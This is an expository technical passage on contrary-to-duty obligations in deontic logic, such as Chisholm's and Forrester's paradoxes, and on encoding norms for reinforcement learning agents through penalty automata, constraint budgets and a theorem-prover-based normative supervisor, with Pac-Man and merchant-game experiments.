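Dropping the principle that $Ox$ and $O\neg x$ cannot both be true does not help much. Jones would still have two incompatible duties, which nothing in the story suggests. A single such conflict also makes everything both obligatory and forbidden in all the usual variants of standard deontic logic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

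van der Torre and colleagues give a version that is consistent and free of redundancy. It adds a necessity operator, so that C becomes "necessarily, if Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them", and B changes in the same way. However, $Og$ and $O\neg t$ still combine into $O(g \land \neg t)$, which means that Jones ought to go without telling anyone. Philosophers call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity. In an example about a broken promise, it becomes a duty to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

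### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a related puzzle in 1984. In Chisholm's story, nothing prevents Jones from going and keeping quiet about it. In Forrester's, nobody can fulfil the secondary duty without violating the primary one. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows in slightly shortened form:

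1. It is obligatory that Smith does not murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, it is obligatory that he murders Jones gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. Therefore, it is obligatory that Smith murders Jones gently.
5. If Smith murders Jones gently, then he murders Jones.
6. Therefore, it is obligatory that Smith murders Jones, which contradicts line 1.

The step to line 6 uses the rule of standard deontic logic that if $x$ entails $y$, then $Ox$ entails $Oy$. Forrester suspected that this rule was at fault. Joaquin rejects it because, he argues, obligations apply to imperatives such as "Smith, do this" and not to statements of fact. He also reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

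### Repairs in deontic logic

One response treats conditional obligation, $O(a|b)$, as basic instead of building it from $O$ and "if". Loewer and Belzer write in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that many people took Chisholm's puzzle to show the need for such an operator. Chisholm's norms become $O(g|\top)$, $O(t|g)$ and $O(\neg t|\neg g)$, where $\top$ is always true.

The logic then needs a rule for deriving unconditional duties. Factual detachment derives $Oa$ from $O(a|b)$ if $b$ is true. Jones is not going, so he ought not to tell. Deontic detachment derives $Oa$ from $O(a|b)$ if $b$ is obligatory. Jones ought to go, so he ought to tell. A logic with both rules brings back the contradiction. A norm automaton works like factual detachment, because it checks whether the condition is in the label, not whether it ought to be true.

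Another approach ranks possible situations from best to worst. The obligation $O(a|b)$ is true if $a$ holds in the best situations in which $b$ holds. Goble, in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, names Lewis, Danielsson, van Fraassen and Hansson as pioneers of this idea. For Chisholm's norms, going and telling must rank first, and staying home without telling must rank above staying home after telling. Going without telling can rank anywhere below first, so three strict rankings fit the norms.

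Carmo and Jones instead distinguish ideal from actual obligations. If someone has decided to break a promise, they ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but they actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem ambiguous in this way. It also asks which of the two obligations should guide action, since nobody can fulfil both.

Governatori and Rotolo's *Logic of Violations* treats a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception and represents chains of duties with a connective for reparation. In the chain $a \otimes b \otimes c$, the agent ought to do $a$. If it fails, it ought to do $b$, which compensates for the failure, and if it also fails to do $b$, it ought to do $c$. Lang (2020) later proved that a substantial part of this logic translates into classical modal logic.

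Chains suit legal duties, where paying a fine may compensate for the violation. They suit Forrester's example less well because killing someone gently does not compensate for killing them. Thomason argues that Chisholm's puzzle has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional duties and how the meaning of an unconditional "ought" depends on context.

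### The same loss in temporal logic

Suppose an agent must never do $a$, but if it does $a$, it must do $b$ at the same step. The compliance specifications are $\Box\neg a$ and $\Box(a \rightarrow b)$. A designer who joins them with "and" loses the contrary-to-duty obligation:

$$\Box\neg a \land \Box(a \rightarrow b) \;\equiv\; \Box\neg a.$$

If $a$ never happens, then "if $a$, then $b$" is true at every step, so the second conjunct adds nothing. Turning the formula into a violation specification does not help, because the combined violation condition $\Diamond a \lor \Diamond(a \land \neg b)$ is equivalent to $\Diamond a$.

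In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call a run fully compliant if it violates no norm, and weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, it complies with an associated contrary-to-duty obligation. If no other norm conflicts with the primary obligation or its contrary-to-duty obligation, the designer can delete the contrary-to-duty obligation from a formula for full compliance and get an equivalent formula. Under some further conditions, the designer can likewise delete the primary obligation from a formula for weak compliance.

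| Run | Full compliance, $\Box\neg a$ | Weak compliance, $\Box(a \rightarrow b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never does $a$ | true | true |
| The agent does $a$, each time with $b$ | false | true |
| The agent does $a$ at least once without $b$ | false | false |

The norms distinguish between no murder, gentle murder and violent murder, but a single formula can only be true or false. Under full compliance, gentle murder counts the same as violent murder, while under weak compliance it counts the same as no murder. Weak compliance may be acceptable for a legal duty that the offender can discharge by paying compensation, but Neufeld and colleagues reject it for murder.

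The researchers tested both formulas on a "pacifist" merchant that must stay out of dangerous areas and, if it is in one, must negotiate by unloading its inventory. Under full compliance, the merchant could not leave the area around its home, because every way out led through danger. Under weak compliance, the best path went through both dangerous areas, including the avoidable one. Because labels covered only states, the researchers described unloading as a change from carrying something to carrying nothing. Taken literally, this formula also counts a merchant that arrives in danger with an empty inventory as a violator, since it has nothing to unload.

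### Separate penalties

A normative restraining bolt can keep the two norms apart by giving each one its own automaton and penalty:

$$\big(\Diamond a,\; -p_1\big), \qquad \big(\Diamond(a \land \neg b),\; -p_2\big).$$

The table shows the total cost of one act.

| What the agent does | Primary norm | Contrary-to-duty norm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not do $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does $a$ and $b$ | $p_1$ | 0 | $p_1$ |
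| Does $a$ without $b$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_1 + p_2$ |

Both penalties are positive, so the three totals are always in the right order. Removing either norm makes two of the totals equal. The table also fits Forrester's example. Gentle murder incurs a smaller total penalty than violent murder, but no rule derives a duty to murder from this difference, and not murdering still incurs no penalty.

The method extends to longer chains such as $a \otimes b \otimes c$. The designer can set a penalty $p_1$ for not doing $a$, $p_2$ for doing neither $a$ nor $b$, and $p_3$ for doing none of the three. The total is then 0 if the agent does $a$, $p_1$ if it does $b$ but not $a$, $p_1 + p_2$ if it does only $c$, and $p_1 + p_2 + p_3$ if it does none of them. If $b$ is meant to compensate fully for not doing $a$, the designer leaves out $p_1$ so that the total is zero once the agent has done $b$. The agent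 then has no reason to prefer $a$ apart from the burden of doing $b$.

The right order of totals does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent also earns reward from its task. Suppose doing $a$ gains $G$ points and doing $b$ loses $B$ points, without discounting. Once the agent has done $a$, it has incurred $p_1$ either way, so it does $b$ only if

$$p_2 > B.$$

Before doing $a$, it compares the gain with the penalty plus the cheaper way of continuing. It refrains only if

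$$p_1 + \min(p_2, B) > G.$$

The contrary-to-duty obligation therefore also discourages the original violation. If doing $a$ gains 60 points and doing $b$ loses 55, a penalty $p_1$ of just over 5 is enough to deter $a$, as long as $p_2$ is above 55. A small penalty for the primary norm may mean only that the agent has little left to gain from violating it, not that the norm is unimportant.

### Chisholm's norms as three penalties

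Chisholm's set needs three penalties: $p_1$ for not going, $p_2$ for going without telling and $p_3$ for telling without going. Suppose first that Jones makes both choices at one step, which the label `due` marks. The bolt is then

$$\big(\Diamond(\mathit{due} \land \neg g),\, -p_1\big), \quad \big(\Diamond(\mathit{due} \land g \land \neg t),\, -p_2\big), \quad \big(\Diamond(\mathit{due} \land \neg g \land t),\, -p_3\big).$$

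Sentence D is a fact about what Jones does, so it appears in the labels and has no penalty. The last three columns use different values of $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$.

| What Jones does | Total | (50, 20, 60) | (20, 50, 60) | (20, 50, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes without telling | $p_2$ | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Stays without telling | $p_1$ | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Stays after telling | $p_1 + p_3$ | 110 | 80 | 30 |

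All three choices rank going and telling best, and rank silence above telling if Jones stays at home. They differ only in where they rank going without telling, which is second best in one column, third in another and worst in the last. These are the three strict rankings that the norms allow.

The disagreement matters if Jones's telephone is broken. With penalties of 50, 20 and 60, he does best to go anyway. With either of the other sets, he does best to stay at home, because turning up unannounced carries a larger penalty than not turning up. Most people would probably want Jones to go, assuming that his neighbours need help more than they need notice. But the four sentences don't establish this, so the designer has to decide it when choosing the penalties. A designer who makes the penalties equal is also deciding that the two outcomes are equally bad.

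Carmo and Jones proposed several tests for a solution to the puzzle, and the penalties pass most of them. They do not produce a contradiction, all three affect the ranking, and the automata record each violation. The two conditional norms have the same form. The lowest-penalty outcome overall corresponds to the ideal obligation, and the lowest-penalty outcome still available corresponds to the actual one, so "ought" does not need two meanings. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, since going without telling incurs the penalty $p_2$. But the penalties rank outcomes and do not derive duties, so a lawyer who wanted to know what Jones in the puzzle is obliged to do, and why, would still need a deontic logic.

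### When the two acts happen at different times

In practice, Jones would tell his neighbours before setting out. When he telephones, nobody knows yet whether he will go, so an automaton has to record the call in its state. The table combines the three norms in one automaton, with columns for the next state and the penalty. If Jones telephones and leaves in the same step, the call counts as coming first.

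| Current state | Jones telephones | Jones goes | It is too late to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$, has not told | $q_1$, 0 | end, $p_2$ | end, $p_1$ |
| $q_1$, has told | $q_1$, 0 | end, 0 | end, $p_1 + p_3$ |

Jones now has to act under uncertainty. Suppose he intends to go, but something will prevent him with probability $x$. If he telephones, his expected penalty is $x(p_1 + p_3)$. If he does not, it is $xp_1 + (1-x)p_2$. Telephoning is better when

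$$x < \frac{p_2}{p_2 + p_3}.$$

With $p_2 = 20$ and $p_3 = 60$, Jones should telephone only if the chance of being prevented is below 25%. Chisholm's sentences do not specify how sure he has to be, so choosing the ratio between these two penalties adds another judgement to the norms.

The encoding also loses the direction of a conditional duty. "If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell" and "if Jones tells, he ought to go" have the same violation condition, $\neg g \land t$. When the call comes first, the automaton for sentence C is the same as one for a promise that Jones must keep before a deadline. The agent's costs are identical, but a reader of the formula alone cannot determine whether the norm was a contrary-to-duty obligation or an ordinary one.

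In other cases, the violation comes well before the repair. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if they break the promise. The violation specifications are

$$\Diamond\big(\mathit{promise} \land (\neg\mathit{help}\; U\; \mathit{friday\_over})\big),$$

$$\Diamond\big(\mathit{promise} \land (\neg\mathit{help}\; U\; (\mathit{friday\_over} \land (\neg\mathit{apologise}\; U\; \mathit{saturday\_over})))\big).$$

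The formula for the missing apology repeats the whole condition for the broken promise because each automaton reads only the labels, not the other automata's verdicts. If the designer later adds an exception to the promise, they must change both formulas, or the agent will incur a penalty for not apologising for something it was allowed to do. A program could avoid the repetition by passing each violation to the other automata as an extra label.

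### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues returned to the pacifist merchant when they introduced normative restraining bolts in 2024. Their labels now included actions, so they could refer to unloading directly:

$$\big(\Diamond\,\mathit{at\_danger},\; -5\big), \qquad \big(\Diamond(\mathit{at\_danger} \land \mathit{attack} \land \neg\mathit{unload}),\; -120\big).$$

They also made the merchant keep moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded its inventory in the first area and then took the detour around the second, although the direct route had more resources. Neufeld and colleagues explain that separate penalties allow the program to punish the merchant for entering and again if it fails to negotiate.

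| Encoding | First dangerous area | Second dangerous area |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (2022) | The merchant cannot leave home | Not reached |
| Weak compliance (2022) | Enters | Enters |
| Separate penalties (2024) | Enters and unloads | Avoids |

The comparison is informative but not a controlled experiment, because the researchers picked the 2022 paths by hand and revised the game before 2024. The 2024 result also comes from a single trajectory on one map.

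The actual costs can be higher than 5 and 125 because the program adds a cost for every step on which a violation condition is true. The table assumes that leaving an area takes a separate step after the attack ends.

| What the merchant does | Steps in the area | Penalty for danger | Penalty for not unloading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unloads, then leaves | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
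| Fights, then leaves | 2 | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Tries to escape three times, unloads, then leaves | 5 | 25 | 360 | 385 |

The merchant avoided the second area only because the program reset the automaton for $\Diamond\,\mathit{at\_danger}$ after each violation. Without resets, entering the second area would have added nothing to the merchant's penalty for danger, so the ban would have given it no reason to take the detour.

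The duty to unload would still have applied in the second area, since the merchant had not yet violated it. But that duty governs how the merchant behaves under attack and does not forbid entering the area.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues used an algorithm to compute the smallest penalties that produce the same behaviour. They were 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for failing to unload. The 2024 penalties were each about 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. The researchers did not have to decide which norm was more important, because either order gave the same penalties. The norms do not compete in this game, since unloading never requires the merchant to enter an area it could have avoided.

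The difference between 2.9 and 67.7 probably reflects how much reward the merchant gives up by obeying each norm. The penalty for fighting has to outweigh both the lost goods and the game's own punishment for unloading away from the market. A merchant that obeys the other norm would also lose its goods in the second area, so the direct route is worth only slightly more than the detour, and a small penalty is enough to make the merchant take the detour.

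The test had to force the merchant to move. In a related 2025 experiment that did not, a merchant subject only to the ban on dangerous areas circled near its home until the episode timed out. It never violated the ban, so a duty to unload would never have applied.

### A budget of zero

A designer might prefer to set a budget of zero, on the grounds that norms should not be broken at all. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two norms, the constraint is

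$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(w_1 [a]_t + w_2 [a \land \neg b]_t\big)\Big] \le 0,$$

where $[\varphi]_t$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. None of the terms can be negative, so the average is zero only if the agent has no chance of ever doing $a$. The term with $w_2$ is then always zero, and the designer could delete it without changing which policies are allowed. This is the equivalence with $\Box\neg a$ again, even though each norm has its own automaton and weight.

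If the agent cannot avoid $a$, no policy satisfies the constraint. A merchant that unloads and one that fights both exceed the budget, and the constraint does not rank one above the other. Even a small unavoidable risk has this effect. If bandits attack every route with a probability of 1%, every policy that leaves home has a positive expected cost. Under a zero budget, a contrary-to-duty obligation never affects the agent, because the agent must comply with the primary norm while it can, and once it cannot, the constrained problem has no solution.

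Lagrangian relaxation may still produce sensible behaviour. Because the cost always exceeds the budget, the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising until the task reward hardly affects the agent's choice. The agent then picks the policy with the lowest cost, which is to unload in the first area and avoid the second. But this preference comes from the weights, which now work as very large penalties, and the exact behaviour depends on when training stops.

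A positive budget can restore the contrary-to-duty obligation if the designer knows how much violation is unavoidable. With weights of 5 and 120 and no discounting, passing through the first area and unloading has a total cost of 10. A budget of exactly 10 permits this but rules out fighting or also entering the second area. However, on a map where the merchant could avoid all danger, the same budget would allow one unnecessary visit.

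Separate budgets make the choices clearer. Each budget here limits the expected number of violations, and one passage through a dangerous area counts as two.

| Budget for being in danger | Budget for not unloading | What the merchant may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never enter danger (no solution if danger is unavoidable) |
| No limit | 0 | Enter as often as it likes, provided it unloads |
| 2 | 0 | Pass through one area on average, provided it unloads |

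The first two rows correspond to full and weak compliance. The third gives the intended behaviour on the Merchant map, but only because the designer has worked out beforehand that exactly one passage is unavoidable. If each passage instead incurs a penalty, the designer does not need this information, because the merchant avoids unnecessary passages.

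## Defeasible deontic logic and the normative supervisor

A designer who writes one automaton per norm has to work out exceptions, priorities and definitions by hand before writing any formula. Defeasible deontic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion, keeps these as separate rules, and a theorem prover works out what they require in each situation. Researchers at TU Wien first ran such a prover beside a trained agent, then used its output to penalize the agent during training, and also compiled the rules into temporal formulas.

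### Facts, rules and priorities

A theory in this logic contains facts, constitutive rules, regulative rules and a ranking of conflicting rules. A constitutive rule, marked with the subscript $C$, has a conclusion about what is the case, while a regulative rule, marked with $O$, has a conclusion about what is obligatory. Rules also differ in strength.

| Kind of rule | Arrow | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
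| Strict | $\rightarrow$ | The conclusion follows without exception | A sparrow is a bird |
| Defeasible | $\Rightarrow$ | The conclusion follows unless there is evidence against it | Birds fly |
| Defeater | $\leadsto$ | Blocks the opposite conclusion but establishes nothing itself | A penguin may not fly |

A regulative defeater expresses a strong permission because it blocks a prohibition without creating an obligation. When two conflicting rules both apply, a ranking called the superiority relation determines which one prevails.

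Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the full conditions for proving an obligation. The obligation to do $p$ is defeasibly provable if it follows from facts and strict rules alone, or if it meets three conditions:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for the obligation applies, which means that the prover can establish everything in the rule's condition.
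2. The opposite obligation does not follow from facts and strict rules alone.
3. Every rule for the opposite conclusion, including every defeater, either has a condition that the prover can refute or loses to a stronger rule for $p$ that applies.

The notation $+\partial_O\,p$ means that the obligation is provable in this way, and $-\partial_O\,p$ means that a complete search for a proof has failed. SPINdle, an open-source prover for this logic, computes these conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory.

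### A right turn at a red light

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes a traffic code with a prohibition, an exception and two definitions. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. One way to write the code is

$$
\begin{aligned}
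r_1&:\ \mathit{red\_light} \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{proceed} & \qquad r_2&:\ \mathit{turn\_right}, \mathit{safe} \leadsto_O \mathit{proceed}\\
c_1&:\ \mathit{turn\_right} \rightarrow_C \mathit{proceed} & c_2&:\ \mathit{object\_near} \rightarrow_C \neg\mathit{safe}\\
d_1&:\ \Rightarrow_C \neg\mathit{proceed} & d_2&:\ \Rightarrow_C \mathit{safe}
\end{aligned}
$$

Rules $d_1$ and $d_2$ are defaults. Without other information, the prover assumes that the car is not proceeding and that the situation is safe.

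Suppose a car turns right at a red light with nothing nearby. To decide whether the car is obliged not to proceed, the prover reasons as follows:

1. Rule $r_1$ applies because the light is red, so there is an argument for the obligation.
2. No strict rule obliges the car to proceed, so the argument survives for now.
3. Rule $r_2$ is a possible counterargument. The car is turning right, and $d_2$ makes the turn safe because $c_2$ applies only if an object is near. Rule $r_2$ therefore applies.
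4. Nothing ranks $r_1$ above $r_2$, so the defeater blocks the obligation. The car may turn.

If a pedestrian is standing within a metre, the turn counts as unsafe under $c_2$, so the exception fails and the prover can establish that the car must not proceed. Rule $r_1$ does not mention turning, so the prover also needs $c_1$ to conclude that the car is breaking the rule.

| What the car does at the red light | Safe? | Obliged not to proceed? | Proceeding? | Verdict |
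|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | yes | yes | no | complies |
| Turns right, nothing near | yes | no | yes | permitted |
| Turns right, pedestrian near | no | yes | yes | violation |

Suppose a police officer waves the car through, and another rule $r_3$ obliges the car to follow the officer's signal. Rules $r_1$ and $r_3$ conflict, and without a ranking the prover derives neither obligation. If the designer ranks $r_3$ above $r_1$, the car must proceed, and waiting becomes a violation.

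Under Neufeld's definition, a violation occurs when the prover can establish an obligation but cannot establish that the agent has fulfilled it. The waiting car complies only because the default $d_1$ lets the prover conclude that it is not proceeding. Without $d_1$, waiting would also count as a violation, unless `proceed` were one of the environment's own labels. Compliance can therefore become impossible if a designer defines what breaks a norm but not what fulfils it.

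### The supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached SPINdle to an agent that had already finished training. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement‑learning policies*, described the design in more detail and tested it on more sets of norms. Before each action, the supervisor does the following:

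1. It translates the current state into facts and the norms into rules.
2. It runs the prover.
3. It removes every available action that the prover shows to be forbidden. If an action is obligatory, only that action remains.
4. It passes the remaining actions to the agent's policy, which picks the one with the highest expected return.

The test game was a version of Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and eating one then earns 200 points. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

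Pac-Man has no action called "eat", only the four directions and *Stop*, so constitutive rules have to connect the norm to these actions. If Pac-Man is in cell (2,3) and a ghost is in cell (2,5), the translator produces

$$\mathit{pacman}_{2,3},\ \mathit{ghost}_{2,5} \rightarrow_C \mathit{in\_north\_range},$$

$$\mathit{scared},\ \mathit{in\_north\_range},\ O(\neg\mathit{eat}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\mathit{North}.$$

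The ghost is two cells away, but both characters might move into the cell between them. The researchers treated any action that could lead to eating a ghost as eating it. The translator rewrites the location rules for each state, which keeps the theory small; it rarely had more than 50 rules.

Sometimes the norms forbid every available action. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". For each action, it adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, runs the prover again, and computes

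$$\text{score} = \text{number of rules applied} - \text{number of rules defeated}.$$

It forwards the actions with the highest score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The score gives every rule the same weight, so a ban on killing counts no more than a ban on littering. The score also depends on how the designer writes the norms, because splitting one norm into two rules increases its influence.

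### The Pac-Man experiments

The maze measured 20 by 11 cells and contained 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which moved at random. Pac-Man earned 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step. The highest possible score was generally 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. In the 2022 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent for 250 games and then ran 1,000 test games with each set of norms. The table gives the results for a "hungry" agent, which had learned to chase scared ghosts.

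| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

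Under the vegan norm, the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games fell from about 1,740 to 43, and Pac-Man won almost as often as before. Most of the drop in score, about 340 of 398 points, came from the ghosts it no longer ate. Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to obey the same norm and got a similar result, 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues recorded no violations by the supervised hungry agent in 2021, but they ran only 100 games.

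A vegan Pac-Man sometimes has no compliant action, so the 43 ghosts do not mean that the supervisor overlooked 43 chances to comply. Neufeld and colleagues proved that this happens only when Pac-Man is in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on either side, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. *Stop* does not help, since a ghost may move into Pac-Man's cell. The supervisor saves a report whenever it finds no compliant action, and almost all of these reports described the corridor or corner case.

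Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without breaking any rule that applied when it chose its move. If it enters a power pellet's cell at the same moment as a ghost, the game makes the ghost scared and Pac-Man eats it. The ghost was not scared when the prover checked the move, so the prohibition did not apply. In a 100-game test, the vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. The researchers then added rules that kept it away from power pellets when a ghost was near, and it ate none in the next 100 games. A drop from one ghost to none is too small to show that the extra rules worked. In the 1,000-game tests, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without them.

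Two further tests combined a prohibition with a permission that took effect after a violation. An "all-or-nothing" Pac-Man had to avoid ghosts until it had eaten one, and could then eat any ghost. A "switching" Pac-Man could then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first one it ate. The prover has no memory, so the program recorded the violation by adding a fact, `violated`, to all later states. In a norm automaton, the automaton's state would record it.

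The all-or-nothing Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games. The switching version committed 57 and ate 68. The researchers thought violations rose because the agent kept earning rewards from permitted ghosts and so learned to seek out situations where it would have to eat one. But a rise from about 43 to 55 or 57 in 1,000 games could easily be due to chance.

They tested a contrary-to-duty obligation on a single game state. Under this obligation, if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. With one scared ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest, every action risked eating a ghost. Moving east or west would have violated both the ban on eating ghosts and the obligation, while *Stop* would have violated only the ban, so the supervisor recommended *Stop*. The example shows that choosing actions by the lesser-evil score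 can satisfy such an obligation, but not how often it does so over a whole game.

Checking for compliant actions took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per step, and finding a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds. These times are short enough for Pac-Man, but the prover has to run before every action the agent takes.

### Only the next step

The results for the Pac-Man agent that had to avoid power pellets show the supervisor's main weakness. A player can win without power pellets, but this agent won only 13.9% of its games. One reason is that the ban turned each power pellet into an obstacle, which gave the ghosts more places to trap Pac-Man. The other is that the policy did not take the ban into account. It kept choosing the forbidden direction, the supervisor kept removing that choice, and the second-best action was sometimes *Stop*. Pac-Man could then stand in front of the pellet until a ghost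 caught it.

The supervisor also cannot steer an agent away from a violation that is several steps ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road, and the car has to turn back. If the street leading there is one-way, turning back is illegal too, so the car must break one rule or the other. A planner that took the norms into account from the start would have chosen a different street.

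### Punishment during training

Also in 2022, Neufeld used the prover to train the agent. After each action in training, the program checks whether that action was provably forbidden. The agent receives a punishment of −1 if it was and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* calls this norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent learns two estimates for every state and action, $Q_R$ for the return from its task and $Q_N$ for its future punishments. It chooses in lexicographic order, first keeping the actions with the best $Q_N$ and then picking the one with the best $Q_R$ among them.

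The size of the punishment does not affect this choice. Changing it from −1 to −50 multiplies every policy's expected punishment by 50, so the same policies remain best. The designer therefore does not have to compare the value of the norms with that of the task. The paper also tests a weighted sum, $Q_R + w\,Q_N$, where choosing the weight $w$ does require that comparison. An existing algorithm can compute a suitable weight.

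Neufeld tested both versions in a small Pac-Man game with a 5 by 3 grid, one ghost and 11 food pellets. The norm required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". Under the constitutive rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games. The two versions learned the same policy, so they share a row in the table.

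| Training | Supervisor in the test games? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Task and norms | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
| Task and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped an agent without norm training from eating ghosts, but that agent then lost most of its games. Norm training alone reduced the number of ghosts eaten by five-sixths, to 142 in 1,000 games. Adding the supervisor to the norm-trained agent reduced the number to 1, which was an accident at the power pellet. Nearly all of the violations left after norm training had therefore been avoidable, so the agent's learned estimates were evidently not accurate enough to produce the maximally compliant policy that the theory describes.

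In a larger maze with two ghosts, a table of every state would have been too big, so the agent estimated returns from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games after norm training with a weighted sum, 43 with the supervisor alone, and 21 with both. With lexicographic order, which ranks compliance strictly above the task, Pac-Man never left its starting position, because it could not violate the norm there and had no reason to accept even a small risk of a violation elsewhere.

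The features caused another problem when Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. A supervised agent without norm training used the permission straight away, eating 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The agent trained on the norms still avoided both colours, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing them by colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. The supervisor gets the colours from its facts, but a learning agent can respect a distinction only if its features include it.

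### When every action is a violation

Giving every forbidden action the same penalty fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do $a$, and ought to do $b$ if it does not do $a$, but only $b$ and $c$ are available. Under the theory's rules, the agent can do only one action at a time, so the duty to do $a$ forbids both $b$ and $c$. The agent receives −1 for either, even though it ought to do $b$.

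Neufeld demonstrated the problem in 2024 with the pacifist merchant. After norm-guided training, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area. In the first, it fought the bandits instead of unloading its goods to negotiate. Fighting and unloading carried the same punishment, and fighting let the merchant keep its goods.

The earlier supervisor also had a problem with obligations that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. The 2021 and 2022 papers derived prohibitions on concrete acts from prohibitions on abstract ones, as in the rule that forbids *North* because it counts as eating. Suppose a designer treats obligations the same way, and both unloading and singing count as negotiating. A duty to negotiate then becomes a duty to unload and a duty to sing. The merchant can do only one at a time, so the two duties conflict, although either act should be enough.

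Neufeld solved this by first adding the chosen action to the facts and then looking for unfulfilled obligations. If the merchant sings, the prover concludes that it is negotiating and finds no breach of that duty. The same applies if it unloads. Neufeld then made the program count the unfulfilled obligations for each state and action, and added this count to the agent's decision rule:

1. Keep the actions with the best $Q_N$.
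2. Among these, keep the actions with the fewest violations at the current step.
3. Among these, choose the action with the best $Q_R$.

If a merchant is attacked in a dangerous area, unloading involves one violation, for being there, while fighting involves two. The trained merchant unloaded in the first area and avoided the second. Neufeld also tested a map on which avoiding the second area would force the merchant through two more. On that map, the merchant entered the second area and unloaded, because this led to fewer violations overall.

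$Q_N$ does not use the count and still adds only 1 for each step with any violation. The policy therefore minimises the discounted number of steps with a violation, which can differ from the number of violations. For example, one step that breaks five norms counts for less than two steps that break one norm each.

In the merchant example, violation counting works because fighting and unloading both end the attack in one step, so their $Q_N$ values are equal and the agent can choose between them by violation count. If unloading took two steps, the merchant would spend longer in danger, unloading would have a worse $Q_N$, and the agent would fight. The decision rule also relies on exact ties, which are unlikely between estimates learned from random outcomes.

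Neufeld considered punishing worse violations more heavily but did not do so, because a designer would again have to find suitable weights. Normative restraining bolts use such weights, so they can count several violations at the same step.

### Running the prover in advance

The prover's verdict depends only on the labels and the chosen action, so the prover doesn't need to run again when the same combination recurs. Neufeld ran it once for each action under every combination of the labels that appear in the rules, and stored the number of violations in a table called a normative filter. Building the table for the pacifist merchant took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes then took about 21 milliseconds instead of 4,542. At the reported speeds, the filter saves time overall after about 330 episodes.

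Neufeld and colleagues had used a similar search in 2022 to turn defeasible rules into a temporal formula. Their basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a possible set of labels and treat it as the facts.
2. Ask the prover which obligations hold.
3. If the prover cannot establish that the agent fulfils all of them, mark the set as bad.
4. Repeat this for every possible set, and write a formula that forbids the bad ones at every step.

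The traffic rules above involve three labels, `red_light`, `turn_right` and `object_near`, which form eight possible sets. Only the set with all three is bad. The compliance specification is therefore

$$\Box\neg(\mathit{red\_light} \land \mathit{turn\_right} \land \mathit{object\_near}).$$

Its negation is a violation specification whose automaton needs only two states. The six rules are now a single condition that the agent can train on without a prover.

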